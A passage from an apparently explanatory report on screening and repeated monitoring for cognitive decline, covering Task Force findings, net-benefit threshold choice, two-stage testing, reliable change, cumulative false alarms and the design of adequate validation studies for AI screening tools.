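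Fowler attributes the refusals partly to stigma and partly to the lack of drugs for dementia, though the second reason may have weakened since the trial. *Examining the benefits and harms of Alzheimer's disease screening for family members* (Fowler, Head and colleagues, 2020) set out the plan for a later trial, which studied relatives. OrthoAtlanta's *Dementia Screening Safe For Families, Trial Finds* reports that screening made no difference to the relatives' mental health and did not make them more capable as carers. Fowler concludes that screening needs better systems of diagnosis and care around it. That is a fair reading of both trials, but the same kind of explanation could excuse almost any disappointing result, and only a trial that includes such care can test it.

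### The Task Force's finding and its delayed update

On this evidence, the Task Force gave screening for cognitive impairment an "I" in February 2020, for insufficient evidence to weigh benefits against harms. It had reached the same conclusion in 2014. Some commenters on the draft read the "I" as advice against screening, and the Task Force replied that it recommends neither for nor against. Its chair at the time, Douglas Owens, asked for research on whether early detection helps patients, carers and doctors make decisions, according to AAFP's *Evidence Lacking on Cognitive Impairment Screening in Older Adults* (2020).

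The statement covers people aged 65 and over who live in the community and have no recognised signs or symptoms. The panel does not count a doctor's examination prompted by a memory complaint as screening. This distinction is hard to apply in practice because between 50% and 75% of adults have at least minor concerns about their memory, so a company could describe many older customers as symptomatic.

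The USPSTF is updating its review, and the draft research plan is stricter about evidence than many developers of AI tools are. It excludes case-control studies of accuracy, which recruit known patients and healthy people separately, and studies that recruit from memory or neurology clinics. The invented study would be excluded, as would most real studies of that kind. Wrist sensors and gait analysis fall outside the plan because they don't measure cognition. The treatment section now includes lecanemab and donanemab, so the new review could be more favourable to early detection than the last one.

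USPSTF's *Final Research Plan* (2025) was announced on 12 June 2025, after a month of public comment on the draft. The panel's work then stalled. Reuters' *US Health Secretary Kennedy Jr. adds eight new members* (2026) reports the appointments of 17 September 2026. In November the new panel held the first meeting to take up recommendations since March 2025, according to AcademyHealth's *The USPSTF Defended Its Purpose. The Fight Is Around It* (2026). The meeting covered cervical cancer, alcohol use, depression around childbirth and lifestyle advice for heart disease. AcademyHealth does not list cognitive screening as a topic, and the 2020 statement still stands. The delay matters financially because most US insurers must pay in full for services that the Task Force grades A or B.

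### Choosing a threshold

Developers and clinics have to set thresholds without waiting for the Task Force. In an example group of 1,000 people, 50 have the condition. Rule A has the error rates of the invented tool at its lower threshold, so it detects 45 of the cases and raises 190 false alarms. Rule B uses a higher threshold, detects 30 cases and raises 10 false alarms.

Overall accuracy doesn't help choose between rules A and B, because a rule that flagged nobody would be right about 950 people, more than rule A's 805. Moving from B to A finds 15 more cases and adds 180 false alarms, or 12 for each extra case. Rule A is better only if the benefit of finding one more case outweighs the harm of 12 false alarms.

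Few people could say offhand how many false alarms a case is worth. It is easier to ask how high the risk of disease would have to be before they wanted the next examination. Call that risk t. A woman who would accept the examination at a risk of 10%, but not at 9%, is exactly undecided at 10%. Among ten people with her risk, one has the condition and nine don't, so for her the benefit of finding one case equals the cost of examining nine healthy people. Each false alarm costs one-ninth of a case. In general it costs t/(1 − t) of a case, which gives a single score for a rule:

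net benefit = TP/n − (FP/n) × t/(1 − t)

TP is the number of cases found, FP the number of false alarms and n the number of people tested. At t = 10%, rule A scores 45/1,000 − (190/1,000) × 1/9 = 0.024 and rule B scores 30/1,000 − (10/1,000) × 1/9 = 0.029, so B is better. At t = 5%, a false alarm counts as one-nineteenth of a case, and A is better because it scores 0.035 and B scores 0.029.

| Risk at which one would act (t) | False alarms worth one case | Flag everyone | Rule A | Rule B |
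|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 49 | 0.031 | 0.041 | 0.030 |
| 5% | 19 | 0 | 0.035 | 0.029 |
| 10% | 9 | −0.056 | 0.024 | 0.029 |
| 20% | 4 | −0.188 | −0.003 | 0.028 |

Flagging nobody always scores zero, so a rule with a negative score does more harm than good. The two rules score the same at t = 1/13, or 7.7%, where 12 false alarms count as much as one detected case. Rule A's score drops below zero at about 19%, which is its precision. If people want an examination only when their risk is above 19%, a flag from rule A isn't enough reason to have one.

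The difference of 0.005 between the rules at t = 10% is per person tested. Across 1,000 people, it is equivalent to finding five more cases with no extra false alarms, or to raising 45 fewer false alarms with no extra missed cases.

Calculating net benefit can change whether a tool seems worth using. Colonel and colleagues tested a speech model at ordinary appointments. At its Chicago error rates, it would flag 130 of the 190 impaired people among 1,000 patients and raise 295 false alarms. Flagged patients would then take a cognitive test of about ten minutes. If a clinic would give that test at a 10% risk of impairment, using the model as a filter has a net benefit of 0.097, compared with 0.100 for testing everyone. The filter is better only if the risk threshold, t, is above 10.4%. It saves work, but a clinic willing to give ten short tests to find one impaired patient has no reason to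 accept the 60 cases it misses.

The right t therefore depends on what the flag triggers. Cleveland Clinic built a calculator that uses seven facts from the medical record, including age, blood pressure and a history of mood disorder. A flag prompts the doctor to consider a short cognitive test, with no automatic referral or diagnosis. A low t makes sense for such a prompt, and the calculator's modest AUC of 0.72, measured on the 337 patients used to build it, may be enough. A spinal tap, or a letter telling a patient that an algorithm has flagged possible dementia, should need a much higher t.

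Patients also disagree about t, the risk above which an examination is worth having. Someone who lives alone and wants to settle their affairs may want an examination at a 3% risk, while someone who would refuse any treatment may not want one at 40%. A tool that reports only "flagged" or "not flagged" applies the same t to both. Reporting the risk itself lets each patient apply their own t, provided that the risk is accurate. A score that ranks people well can still give risks that are far too high or too low.

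The formula also gives every case the same weight. Lowering the threshold mostly adds borderline cases, and many people with MCI later test as normal. Some of rule A's 15 extra cases would probably be of this kind, and finding them may bring little benefit. Others could be the people with mild Alzheimer's disease who stand to gain most from the new drugs. Nobody yet knows which group is larger in a screened population, so it is better to compare rules across a range of t than to settle on one value. The formula also covers only one round of testing, and false alarms add up when people repeat a test every year.

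### Two tests in sequence

A second test can remove many of the false alarms that come with a low threshold. Usually everyone takes a cheap test with high sensitivity, and the people it flags then take a more expensive one with high specificity. The first test must be sensitive because the people it clears don't get the second.

If all 235 people flagged by rule A took a second test with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, it would correctly confirm about 40 of the 45 cases and wrongly confirm 19 of the 190 false alarms. Precision would rise from 19% to 68%. The net benefit would be about 0.039 at t = 5% and 0.038 at t = 10%, better than either rule alone. These net benefits are slightly too high because they ignore the burden of the second test on the 171 healthy people it clears.

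The calculation assumes that the two tests make unrelated errors. If half of the 190 people failed the first test because of something that also misleads the second, such as taking both tests in a foreign language, about 105 false alarms would remain and precision would be only 28%. The second test should therefore measure something different, so a blood test or a night in a sleep laboratory is a better check on a speech program than another speech program.

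The number of cases found also depends on how many flagged people return for the second step. If two-thirds refuse, as in the Indiana trial, only about 15 of the 45 cases flagged by rule A would reach an examination, as would about 10 of those flagged by rule B. At that rate of refusal, persuading people to come back would find more cases than any adjustment of the threshold.

PREDICT-PD, a British study that looks for people at risk of Parkinson's disease, shows how such a pathway tests fewer people at each stage. In the first phase that Virameteekul and colleagues propose, adults aged 50 and over spend 20 to 30 minutes online. They answer questions about their health, tap keys to test their movement, and take a smell test sent by post. The program starts from the usual risk at the person's age and adjusts it for each finding. In the second phase, people at higher risk come in for an examination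 and, where needed, a night in a sleep laboratory.

About 15% of people who screen positive on a questionnaire for REM sleep behaviour disorder have it, and about 10% of people with the disorder develop Parkinson's or a related disease each year. Of 100 people who screen positive, about 15 would therefore have the disorder, and one or two of them would be diagnosed with Parkinson's or a related disease each year, or about six over five years. At the lower rate of 6.3% a year that Lopes and colleagues cite, about four would be diagnosed over five years.

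If all 100 went straight to the laboratory, 85 would spend a night there without having the disorder. A wrist sensor could screen them first. At the error rates ActiTect had in its Oxford test, it would flag about 13 of the 15 people with the disorder and 20 of the other 85, cutting laboratory nights from 100 to about 33. This estimate is probably optimistic, because people who report thrashing in their sleep are likely to move more than the healthy controls in the Oxford test did.

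Virameteekul and colleagues prefer to combine several markers, but their method could admit many healthy people to the second phase, because any one of five findings qualifies a person. One of these is a smell score below the 15th percentile for the person's age and sex, which by definition includes about 15% of ordinary people. They offer the lowest third as an alternative cut-off, which would admit even more. However, they allow a programme to limit the second phase to roughly the 15% of participants at highest risk. They also advise researchers who disclose results to describe the risk as a probability that may change, and to offer counselling about false positives.

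PREDICTOM, a European project, is trying the same approach for dementia. Its software combines health and lifestyle risks with cognitive scores adjusted for age, sex and education. According to PREDICTOM's *AI-Powered Screening Tool Helps Identify People at Higher Risk of Dementia*, 1,180 people had completed the home assessment by May 2026. The researchers selected 189 higher-risk and 202 lower-risk participants for more detailed tests. Including the lower-risk group is a good decision because it will show how many cases the software misses. Adding the cognitive scores increased the number of people classed as at elevated risk by 28%, but the researchers cannot tell how many of the additional classifications are correct until they have compared the results with biomarkers.

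### Blood tests as the second step

For Alzheimer's disease, the second test will increasingly be a blood test. The *Alzheimer's Association Clinical Practice Guideline on the use of blood-based biomarkers* (2025) covers people with measurable cognitive impairment whom specialists are already assessing. According to Alzheimer Europe, the guideline says a blood test used for triage, to decide who goes on to a brain scan or spinal-fluid test, should have at least 90% sensitivity and 75% specificity. A blood test that replaces the scan or spinal-fluid test needs at least 90% for both.

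Both standards require the same sensitivity because a negative result ends testing in either case. Specificity can be lower for triage because a false alarm leads only to a confirmatory test. In a memory clinic with 1,000 patients, half of whom have the disease, a triage test that just meets the standard flags 450 patients correctly and 125 wrongly. The other 425 avoid a scan or a spinal tap, but 50 of them have the disease. A replacement test that just meets its standard also flags 450 patients correctly but 50 wrongly, so one positive result in ten is wrong, with no later test to correct it.

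The replacement test would have lower precision outside the clinic, where the disease is rarer. At 5% prevalence, about two in three positive results would be wrong. Practical Neurology's *Alzheimer’s Association Issues Its First Blood-Based Biomarker Guideline for Alzheimer’s Diagnosis* quotes the guideline's advice that no one should have the blood test before a comprehensive clinical evaluation, and that doctors should consider beforehand how likely the disease is. Lower precision where the disease is rare is one reason for this advice. An app that sent everyone it flagged straight to a blood test would not follow the advice, and under rule A, about four in five of the people it sent would be healthy.

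## Repeated monitoring and change from a personal baseline

A screening test compares a person with other people on one occasion. A phone test or wrist sensor used for years can also compare them with a personal baseline, meaning their own earlier results. This comparison avoids flagging people just because they have always walked slowly or spelled badly. Accent and schooling also matter less, provided they affect every test equally.

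A personal baseline can also catch a large drop in someone who started well above average, which norms tend to miss. *The challenges of implementing hybrid baselines* (Just, Tedeschi and colleagues, 2026) points out that norms describe how much people differ from one another, which is a poor guide to how much one person varies from week to week.

### How large a change must be

Scores vary even when nothing is wrong, because people sleep badly, lose concentration or guess luckily. The usual check is the reliable change index, which *Multimodal Neurorehabilitation Including Auditory EEG Neurofeedback* credits to Jacobson and Truax. It uses the test-retest correlation, r, which measures how closely people's results on one occasion match their results on another (1 is a perfect match). If SD is the standard deviation of scores across people, a single score has a random error of about SD × √(1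 − r). The difference between two scores contains two such errors. If nothing has changed, 95% of differences will be smaller than

1.96 × SD × √(2(1 − r)),

so only a larger difference counts as a reliable change. With r = 0.70, the square root is √0.6, or 0.77, and the limit is about 1.5 standard deviations.

On a word-recall test with an average of 20 and a standard deviation of 4, that limit is 6.1 words, so a drop of 7 words triggers a flag. A man who used to recall 28 words is flagged when he recalls 21, although he is still above average. A woman who has always recalled 13 is not flagged, although she would be classed as impaired under a norm with a cut-off of 14. Someone who started at 20 has to fall to 13 to be flagged, which is already below the norm's cut-off. With a test this noisy, comparing two single scores helps mainly people who started far from the average.

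Many remote tests are about this noisy. *Remote, self-administered, smartphone cognitive testing in a registry-based cohort* reports correlations of 0.61 to 0.85 among 1,815 adults who took phone tests three times in two weeks. The limits for these tests would range from 1.7 standard deviations at the lowest correlation to 1.1 at the highest.

Averaging several tests lowers the limit because random errors partly cancel out. If a tool compares the average of k early tests with the average of k later ones, the limit is divided by the square root of k. The last column of the table shows how long a person who loses 0.25 standard deviations a year would take to reach each limit.

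| Tests averaged at each end | Smallest reliable change (r = 0.70) | Years of decline needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.52 SD | 6.1 |
| 4 | 0.76 SD | 3.0 |
| 12 | 0.44 SD | 1.8 |

The gains are this large only if the errors are unrelated. A chest infection or a spell of poor sleep can lower every score in a month. If a third of the error variance comes from causes that last all month, four tests in that month lower the limit only to 1.07 standard deviations, and further tests that month cannot bring it below 0.88.

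### Practice, illness and ageing

Practice raises scores and can hide a decline. Researchers correct for it by estimating the average gain from repeating the test and allowing for that gain when they judge each person's change. *Longitudinal neurobehavioral profiles in children and young adults*, a study of people with a genetic syndrome, shifts the limits of expected change to centre on the average gain. If people typically recall two more words the second time, a fall of 4.1 words is as unusual as a fall of 6.1 would be without practice.

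A reliable change may have nothing to do with brain disease. In *Cognitive Outcomes After Transcranial Magnetic Stimulation for the Treatment of Late-Life Depression*, older patients took several tests before and after treatment. On a word-learning test, 20% improved reliably after correction for practice, compared with the 5% expected by chance. Recovery from depression could explain this, as could a larger practice effect than the researchers had allowed for. A new sedative or worsening hearing can lower scores, and a hip operation can change someone's walking for months.

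The number of people who appear to decline also depends on the method used to measure change. *Methodological Challenges in Determining Longitudinal Associations* applied three methods to the same 102 older adults, tested a year apart. Raw score changes showed a decline on at least one test in 88 people, compared with 66 for a method that predicts each person's second score from the first and 8 for the reliable change index. Even those 8 may not have declined, because with a cut-off of 1.96 and six unrelated tests, chance alone would flag about 14 of 102 stable people.

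Healthy people also decline with age, so a tool has to compare a person's rate of decline with the rate expected at that age. Processing speed fell by 0.088 standard deviations a year in the Lothian group. Suppose a tool with r = 0.70 keeps a well-measured baseline from a person's first year and sets its threshold so that 1% of scores would trigger a flag if the person stayed stable. After five years of ordinary slowing, about 6% of that person's scores would trigger a flag.

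### A weekly memory test

Weekly testing is practical even for people with impaired memory. Hake, van der Velde and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable detection and continuous monitoring of memory dysfunction in mild cognitive impairment*, followed 24 people with MCI and 27 healthy controls for up to a year. Once a week, participants spent eight minutes at home learning pairs, such as a country and its capital, and choosing the right answer from four options. The topic changed every week. On average, participants stayed in the study for 48 weeks and completed 39 tests.

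The program treats a memory as a set of traces, one for each time the person has seen the pair, and each trace fades with time. After every answer, it uses the person's accuracy and speed to update its estimate of how fast they forget that pair, then uses the estimate to decide when to repeat it. The final score summarises the speed of forgetting across all the pairs. Healthy young adults typically score 100. The controls averaged 83 and the people with MCI averaged 64.

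The correlation between scores from different weeks averaged 0.70 overall, 0.65 among the controls and 0.56 among the people with MCI. The overall figure is higher because the two groups differ so much. Judging by the week-to-week variation that Hake and colleagues report, two single sessions would have to differ by about 26 points to count as a reliable change, which is more than the 20-point gap between the average control and the average person with MCI. Comparing averages of 12 sessions would lower the threshold to about 7 points.

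Hake and colleagues describe the practice effect as small, at 0.2% per session. In the controls it was 0.17 points a week, or about 9 points over a year. That is ten times the 0.9 points by which controls' scores fell with each extra year of age. People with MCI gained less than 4 points a year, so a flat score over a year of weekly tests can be a warning sign. The researchers expect the effect to be negligible with monthly testing, but if the gain depends on the number of tests, it would still be about 2 points a year, twice the effect of a year of ageing.

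A year of weekly tests also gives only a rough estimate of one person's trend. With 39 tests, the estimate is uncertain by about 10 points a year in either direction, while the two groups' average trends differed by only 5 points a year.

The paper's headline figure, "up to 87% accuracy", is an AUC of 0.87 calculated from each person's average over all their sessions. With 51 people, a standard approximation gives a 95% confidence interval of 0.77 to 0.97 for that figure. A single session gave an AUC of 0.82, and the Montreal Cognitive Assessment, which takes one sitting, reached 0.86 in the same people. Men made up 19 of the 24 patients but only 8 of the 27 controls, so a rule that flagged every man would have an AUC of 0.75. Adding sex to the averaged scores did not improve them, which suggests that the test measures more than that imbalance. These figures describe how well the test separates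 patients from controls. The researchers leave it to longer studies to find out whether a falling score predicts that a healthy person will develop MCI.

Other work has measured change directly, but in groups. *Smartphone-based detection of subtle memory decline in prodromal Alzheimer’s disease* compared 50 people with MCI and 152 unimpaired people who tested themselves repeatedly at home. The MCI group declined more on one kind of memory task within 30 weeks. Averaging over 50 people cuts random error about sevenfold, so a difference between groups can be clear even when no individual's change is. The researchers say norms for decline on remote tests still have to be developed.

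### Starting from norms and updating them

A personal baseline that adapts to recent results can fall along with a slow decline, so the tool never flags it. Suppose a tool compares each monthly result with the average of the previous 12, and a person loses 0.25 standard deviations a year. The baseline lags by six and a half months, so the person is never more than about 0.14 standard deviations below it, however long the decline lasts. Just and colleagues recommend adding a fixed threshold for everyone and flagging anyone who crosses either limit. This catches the slow decline, but it also brings back flags for people who have always scored low.

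PRISM, the method Sahakyan and Elvevåg propose, instead fixes the baseline early and adjusts it only for age. It begins with a model that predicts a person's first word-recall score, out of 20, from 24 facts such as age, schooling, income and health. This makes it possible to assess even the first result.

After the first test, PRISM combines the predicted and actual scores, giving more weight to the less uncertain one. The actual score gets 72% of the weight, so if the model predicts 11.8 and the person scores 8, the combined estimate is 9.1. This estimate becomes the personal anchor, which PRISM adjusts in later years for the change with age that the model predicts. Each new result updates the estimate of the person's current level, and older results gradually lose weight. In the main dataset, a two-year-old result keeps 67% of its weight.

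PRISM also calculates the probability that the person's trend is downward. It starts from the assumption of no change, so two results rarely move the probability far from 50%. For one participant who was declining, the probability was 55% at the second visit, 90% at the fifth and 98% at the eighth. The program flags a person whose level falls far below the anchor if the probability of decline is at least 50%. It also flags smaller drops if that probability is high, or if it is moderate and the person stays below the anchor for several consecutive visits.

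Sahakyan and Elvevåg developed PRISM on a US survey that tests people every two years, then retuned and retested it on a clinical study with roughly yearly visits. Among people with a lasting decline in cognitive status, PRISM flagged 31% in the survey and 41% in the clinical study at least one visit before the decline appeared. By the visit when it appeared, PRISM had flagged 68% and 56%, respectively.

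These percentages don't show how many stable people PRISM flagged. When the researchers chose its thresholds, they required a specificity of only 70% among people who never worsened. About 30% of the survey's participants met the definition of lasting decline. In a group of 1,000 people with the same rate of decline, PRISM would flag about 205 of the 302 decliners by the time they worsened. If its specificity were only 70%, it would also flag about 209 of the other 698, so about half of the people flagged would not be declining.

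Sahakyan and Elvevåg acknowledge another weakness in the survey result. Word recall supplies 20 of the 27 points on the scale that defines worsening, so the flag and the outcome are partly based on the same evidence. The clinical study avoids most of this overlap because doctors assigned the diagnoses. In both datasets, however, one worse result at a person's final visit counted as lasting decline, even though many people with a single poor result later test as normal.

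### How false alarms add up

A tool with 99% specificity wrongly flags 1% of healthy people at each check. If the errors are independent, monthly checks will wrongly flag 11% of healthy people at least once within a year (1 − 0.99^12), and weekly checks will flag 41%.

| Specificity of each check | Flagged in a year of monthly checks | Flagged in a year of weekly checks | Flagged in five years of monthly checks |
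|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 46% | 93% | 95% |
| 97.5% | 26% | 73% | 78% |
| 99% | 11% | 41% | 45% |
| 99.9% | 1% | 5% | 6% |

The 97.5% row corresponds to the reliable change index, which wrongly classifies 2.5% of stable people as declining at each comparison. In the invented study, a tool with 99% specificity would have had an 82% chance of flagging none of the 20 healthy controls in a single test. If the researchers had tested the same people every month for a year, they could have expected the tool to flag about two of them.

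In practice, a person's errors are correlated from one test to the next. If someone's first few results were high by luck, every later result looks low by comparison. Arthritis affects walking every week, and flu affects several tests in a row. False alarms therefore cluster in certain people. If 1% of healthy people are wrongly flagged each week, the share flagged at least once in a year would usually lie between 1%, if the same people were flagged every time, and 41%, if errors were independent. Clustering does not reduce the total number of false alarms, which averages about one a year for every two healthy people.

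### Rules that wait for more evidence

The simplest protection against false alarms is to act only on two flags in a row. With 99% specificity and independent errors, this cuts false alarms from one in 100 checks to about one in 10,000. But it also delays detection of real decline. If a person has declined enough to have a 50% chance of a flag at each check, the average wait rises from two checks to six. That adds four months with monthly checks, and eight years in a survey that tests people every two years.

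The rule also works less well when errors cluster. If lingering flu raises the chance of a second false flag straight after the first from 1% to 30%, up to 15% of healthy people would get two in a row during a year of weekly tests, instead of 0.5%. Waiting a month before the repeat test would avoid most of these errors but delay the result.

A running sum uses every result, including drops too small to raise a flag alone. At each check, the tool measures how far the score is below the baseline, in units of the random error of one score. It subtracts an allowance of 0.5, adds the remainder to the total, and resets the total to zero if it becomes negative. The tool raises a flag when the total passes 4. Four scores in a row that are each 1.6 units below the baseline add 1.1 each, so the total reaches 4.4 and the tool raises a flag at the fourth check.

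The next table compares the rules with each threshold set so that a stable person gets one false alarm in about 336 checks, or six and a half years of weekly tests. It assumes an accurate baseline, independent errors and r = 0.70, which makes one unit equal to 0.55 standard deviations.

| Rule | Average checks to detect a drop of 0.55 SD | Average checks to detect a drop of 1.6 SD |
|---|---|---|
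| One score at least 2.75 units below baseline | 25 | 1.7 |
| Two in a row at least 1.59 units below | 17 | 2.3 |
| Running sum above 4 | 8 | 2.2 |

The running sum detects a small lasting drop three times as fast as the single-score rule and is barely slower for a large one. But it also adds up any error in the baseline. If the baseline is half a unit too high, a stable person gets a false alarm about every 27 checks under the running sum and every 82 under the single-score rule. A baseline averaged from four tests is at least half a unit too high for about one person in six. Three years of ordinary slowing has nearly the same effect. A running sum therefore needs a long baseline period and a correction for age.

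### A simulation of daily monitoring

Few studies have tested enough people often enough to measure false alarms over time, so some researchers use simulated people instead. *Cogniscope* (Drishti and Farooque, 2025) simulated 200 users who watched five short videos a day for 200 days, wrote summaries and answered questions. A classifier based on changes in their language and viewing habits detected every simulated case of MCI within 50 days, but its precision was 0.43, so more than half of its flags were false alarms.

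All the users were simulated, and the simulation makes detection easy. Healthy users watched a video for 85 to 100 seconds and those with MCI for 60 to 80 seconds, so the ranges don't overlap before the program adds random noise. Users never recovered, whereas many real people with MCI later test as normal. Even so, adding noise cut the F1 score for MCI from 0.87 to 0.58. The perfect detection rate therefore shows little about real people. The false alarms are more informative because they occurred even under unusually favourable conditions.

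A later paper on the same system describes it as a test bed for software and disclaims any clinical validity. Farooque, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Cogniscope*, call their labels "simulated risk states" and propose comparing models at fixed false-alarm rates of 1%, 5% and 10%. These rates need a stated period, because if 1% applied to each daily check and errors were independent, about 87% of healthy users would get at least one false flag within 200 days.

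### What families and clinicians receive

Suppose a medical practice monitors 1,000 older patients every week with 99% specificity per check, and 20 of them begin to decline during the year. The other 980 would receive about 510 false flags, or ten a week. If errors were independent, about 400 healthy people would be flagged at least once. Even if the tool found all 20 declining patients, only about one in 21 people flagged would be declining. The running sum would reduce the false flags to about 150 a year, or three a week, if the baselines were accurate.

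A clinician can plan for three calls a week, but a family sees only one person's flags. A daughter who receives her healthy father's weekly results has a 65% chance of at least one false alarm within two years. After two or three, she may start ignoring the flags, including a correct one. The message could tell her how many healthy people his age get such a flag in a year, which would help her more than the specificity of each check. It could also suggest repeating the test in a month and ask about recent illness, new medicines or a new phone before anyone mentions dementia.

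Farooque and colleagues would show users only neutral statistics and reserve predictions for authorised reviewers. This would spare families most of the false alarms, but reviewers would need time to check every flag, and the person being monitored would have to trust them to pass on the ones that matter.

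## What an adequate validation study looks like

When a tool flags possible decline in an elderly father, his family needs to know how often such flags are wrong in people like him, and only a study of similar people can show that. For example, suppose general practices offered a speech test once to every patient aged 65 and over, and a flag led to a full memory assessment. An adequate study of that use would need about 2,000 participants, nearly all of them healthy. Its designers would have to settle several things before enrolment begins.

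### Fixing the use and the tool

The researchers begin by writing down the intended use: which condition the tool detects, in whom, where, and what happens after it flags someone. The speech test is meant to detect MCI or dementia in patients aged 65 and over who visit the practice for any reason. The intended use determines who belongs in the study and limits where the results apply. A memory clinic would need separate evidence, as would a company that wanted to repeat the test every month.

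Next, the researchers lock the software version, the sound processing, the threshold, and the rule for recordings that the program cannot score. They do all tuning on earlier data, with nested cross-validation if there is little of it. They publicly register the planned analysis so that outsiders can check that nothing changed afterwards. If the locked threshold performs poorly, they still report its results first and propose any better threshold for the next study.

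### Who takes part and what they go through

Staff invite every eligible patient in order of arrival, because staff who can choose tend to pick patients who hear well and enjoy tests. The researchers exclude nobody for very old age, depression, arthritis or poor hearing, because these patients are the most likely to set off false alarms. Depression can slow speech, for example, and someone who mishears the instructions may describe a picture badly.

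If the program cannot score the recordings of 5% of participants and the researchers exclude those people, they are probably excluding the frailest. Counting each unusable recording as a flag is stricter and closer to what a cautious doctor would do.

Every participant has the same examination within a few weeks of the tool's assessment, whatever the tool found. The examining clinicians don't know the tool's result, and the tool's operators don't know the diagnosis. The clinicians avoid the picture description or word list that the tool uses.

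Follow-up for two or three years shows which MCI diagnoses last and whether the false alarms were early detections. If 20% of the falsely flagged people become impaired within three years, against 6% of the unflagged healthy people, the tool responds to something that the clinicians could not yet see. The main result should still count those people as false alarms, because they did not have the target condition on the day of the test.

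An adequate study reports sensitivity, specificity and precision by age band, schooling and first language, with a confidence interval for each figure. It also reports the score of a baseline that uses only demographic data, and the net benefit over a range of risk thresholds.

### How many people

A 95% confidence interval for a percentage p, measured on n people, extends about 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n) to each side. To get a margin of d, the researchers therefore need

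n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / d².

Estimating a specificity of 95% with a margin of 2 points requires 3.84 × 0.0475 / 0.0004, or about 460 healthy people. Estimating a sensitivity of 80% with a margin of 8 points requires 3.84 × 0.16 / 0.0064, or about 100 people with the condition. Healthy people are easy to find, so the number of cases determines the size of the study.

| Prevalence | People needed for 100 cases | Margin on specificity | Precision at 80% sensitivity, 95% specificity |
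|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 500 | 2.1 points | 80% |
| 10% | 1,000 | 1.4 points | 64% |
| 5% | 2,000 | 1.0 point | 46% |
| 1% | 10,000 | 0.4 points | 14% |

Testing more healthy people reduces the uncertainty about a tool's precision. With 460 healthy people, the true specificity could plausibly be between 93% and 97%, which at 5% prevalence means a precision between 38% and 58%. With 1,900, the range for precision narrows to between 41% and 51%.

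Two thousand participants is also a minimum. At 5% prevalence, a sample of that size contains 100 cases on average, but the chance of finding fewer than 97 is more than one in three. Enrolling 2,200 people raises the chance of finding at least 97 to about 90%. If a tenth of participants skip the examination, the study needs to enroll about 2,450. Colonel and colleagues enrolled 27% of the patients they reached in New York, and at that rate researchers would have to contact some 9,000 people.

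Results by age band are much less certain. If the 100 cases are split evenly across four bands, the margin of error on sensitivity is 16 points in each band of 25. If 190 of the healthy participants are over 85, the margin on specificity in that group is 3 points. To reduce it to 2 points, researchers need to recruit about 270 more healthy people over 85, then weight the results so that the extra recruits don't distort the overall figures.

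### Cheaper designs

Examining 2,000 people costs far more than recording them, and most savings come from examining fewer.

| Design | People examined | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Examine everyone flagged and a random half of the rest | About 1,090 | The margin on sensitivity grows from 8 to 10.5 points |
| Examine everyone flagged and a random quarter of the rest | About 630 | The margin grows to 14.5 points |
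| Enrol only patients with memory complaints, if 20% are impaired | 500 | Any evidence about people without complaints |
| Compare 100 memory-clinic patients with 460 healthy volunteers | 560 | A realistic mix of cases and controls, and any direct measure of precision |
| Run the locked tool on an older study's recordings | None | Control over equipment, exclusions and the reference diagnosis |
| Look up diagnoses in medical records | None | Everyone whose impairment no doctor has recorded |

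The first design offers the best value for money because it keeps the right participants and loses only some statistical precision. Comparing clinic patients with volunteers costs about as much as the quarter sample and answers a less useful question. Running a locked tool on old recordings is worth doing before any of the others, since a tool that fails there can be dropped after using only some computing time.

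### Testing whether care changes

Even an accurate tool can fail to help patients. To test whether a tool helps, researchers can screen everyone and randomise only those flagged, giving half of them and their doctors the result at once and the other half after, say, six months. The Indiana trial instead averaged the few people who screened positive with everyone else.

Each half of the trial needs about 175 people to detect a difference of 0.3 standard deviations in quality of life with 80% power. The speech test would flag 175 of every 2,000 patients (80 correctly and 95 wrongly), so testing 4,000 would provide enough people for both halves. The trial would also measure how false alarms affect people.

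This design has an ethical problem, because about 80 people with a real impairment would wait six months for the result. It also depends on people accepting the follow-up examination. If two-thirds refuse, as in Indiana, the average effect falls to a third and the trial needs nine times as many people. Researchers would do better to run a small pilot of the follow-up visit first and begin the trial only if people attend.

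### What the guidelines require

Two current guidelines cover reporting. The *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) applies to any study that develops or tests a model for predicting a health outcome. Researchers who follow it explain how they arrived at their sample size and report performance in key subgroups. *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence* (Sounderajah, Guni and Liu, 2025) covers diagnostic tests and adds 18 new or modified items to a 2015 checklist.

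To meet several STARD-AI items relevant to false alarms, researchers report a full table comparing the tool's flags with diagnoses, the other illnesses among people without the condition, and whether the share of cases matches the share expected where the tool would be used. They also state whether they set the threshold in advance, and give the ages and other characteristics of the training and test groups.

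Neither guideline sets a minimum sample size, so a study of 40 people can follow both fully. Researchers can also leave checklist items blank. One group's filled-in checklist for a study of acoustic features, *The STARD-AI (Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic accuracy-Artificial Intelligence) checklist*, gives a location in the paper for most items but nothing for the intended sample size or for error analysis and fairness.

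*PROBAST+AI* (Moons, Damen and colleagues, 2025) is for judging studies, with 18 questions about how researchers tested a model and 16 about how they built it. The invented study of 20 patients and 20 controls would get a "no" on whether its participants were representative and on whether its sample was large enough. Other questions cover leakage between training and test data, net benefit, and whether researchers repeated every modelling step inside cross-validation. Reviewers also check that, if developers balanced the numbers of patients and controls for training, they did not test the model on the balanced data.

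A "no" does not automatically mean a high risk of bias, because reviewers weigh the answers. Moons and colleagues also let reviewers rate a model as low-risk without any external test if its developers used a large dataset and sound internal validation. That seems too generous for tools that detect decline. The UK Biobank models for early Parkinson's disease came from a very large study, yet they lost much of their accuracy in German and British groups. Reviewers can still record the problem as a concern about applicability, which they rate separately.

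None of the 34 questions requires a comparison with age alone. Shukla and colleagues propose a minimum for voice studies that would fill this gap: the age distributions of cases and controls, a demographic-only baseline on the same data splits, and results within a restricted age range.

### What regulators ask

In the United States, most such software reaches the market through the FDA's 510(k) route, in which the maker shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. A new kind of product with low or moderate risk can use the De Novo route, which creates a category that later products can cite. The maker must support its claims with performance data, but the FDA does not usually require a trial showing that patients fare better. In the European Union, an independent body must generally assess software that informs a diagnosis, and review its clinical evidence,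 before the software can carry the CE mark.

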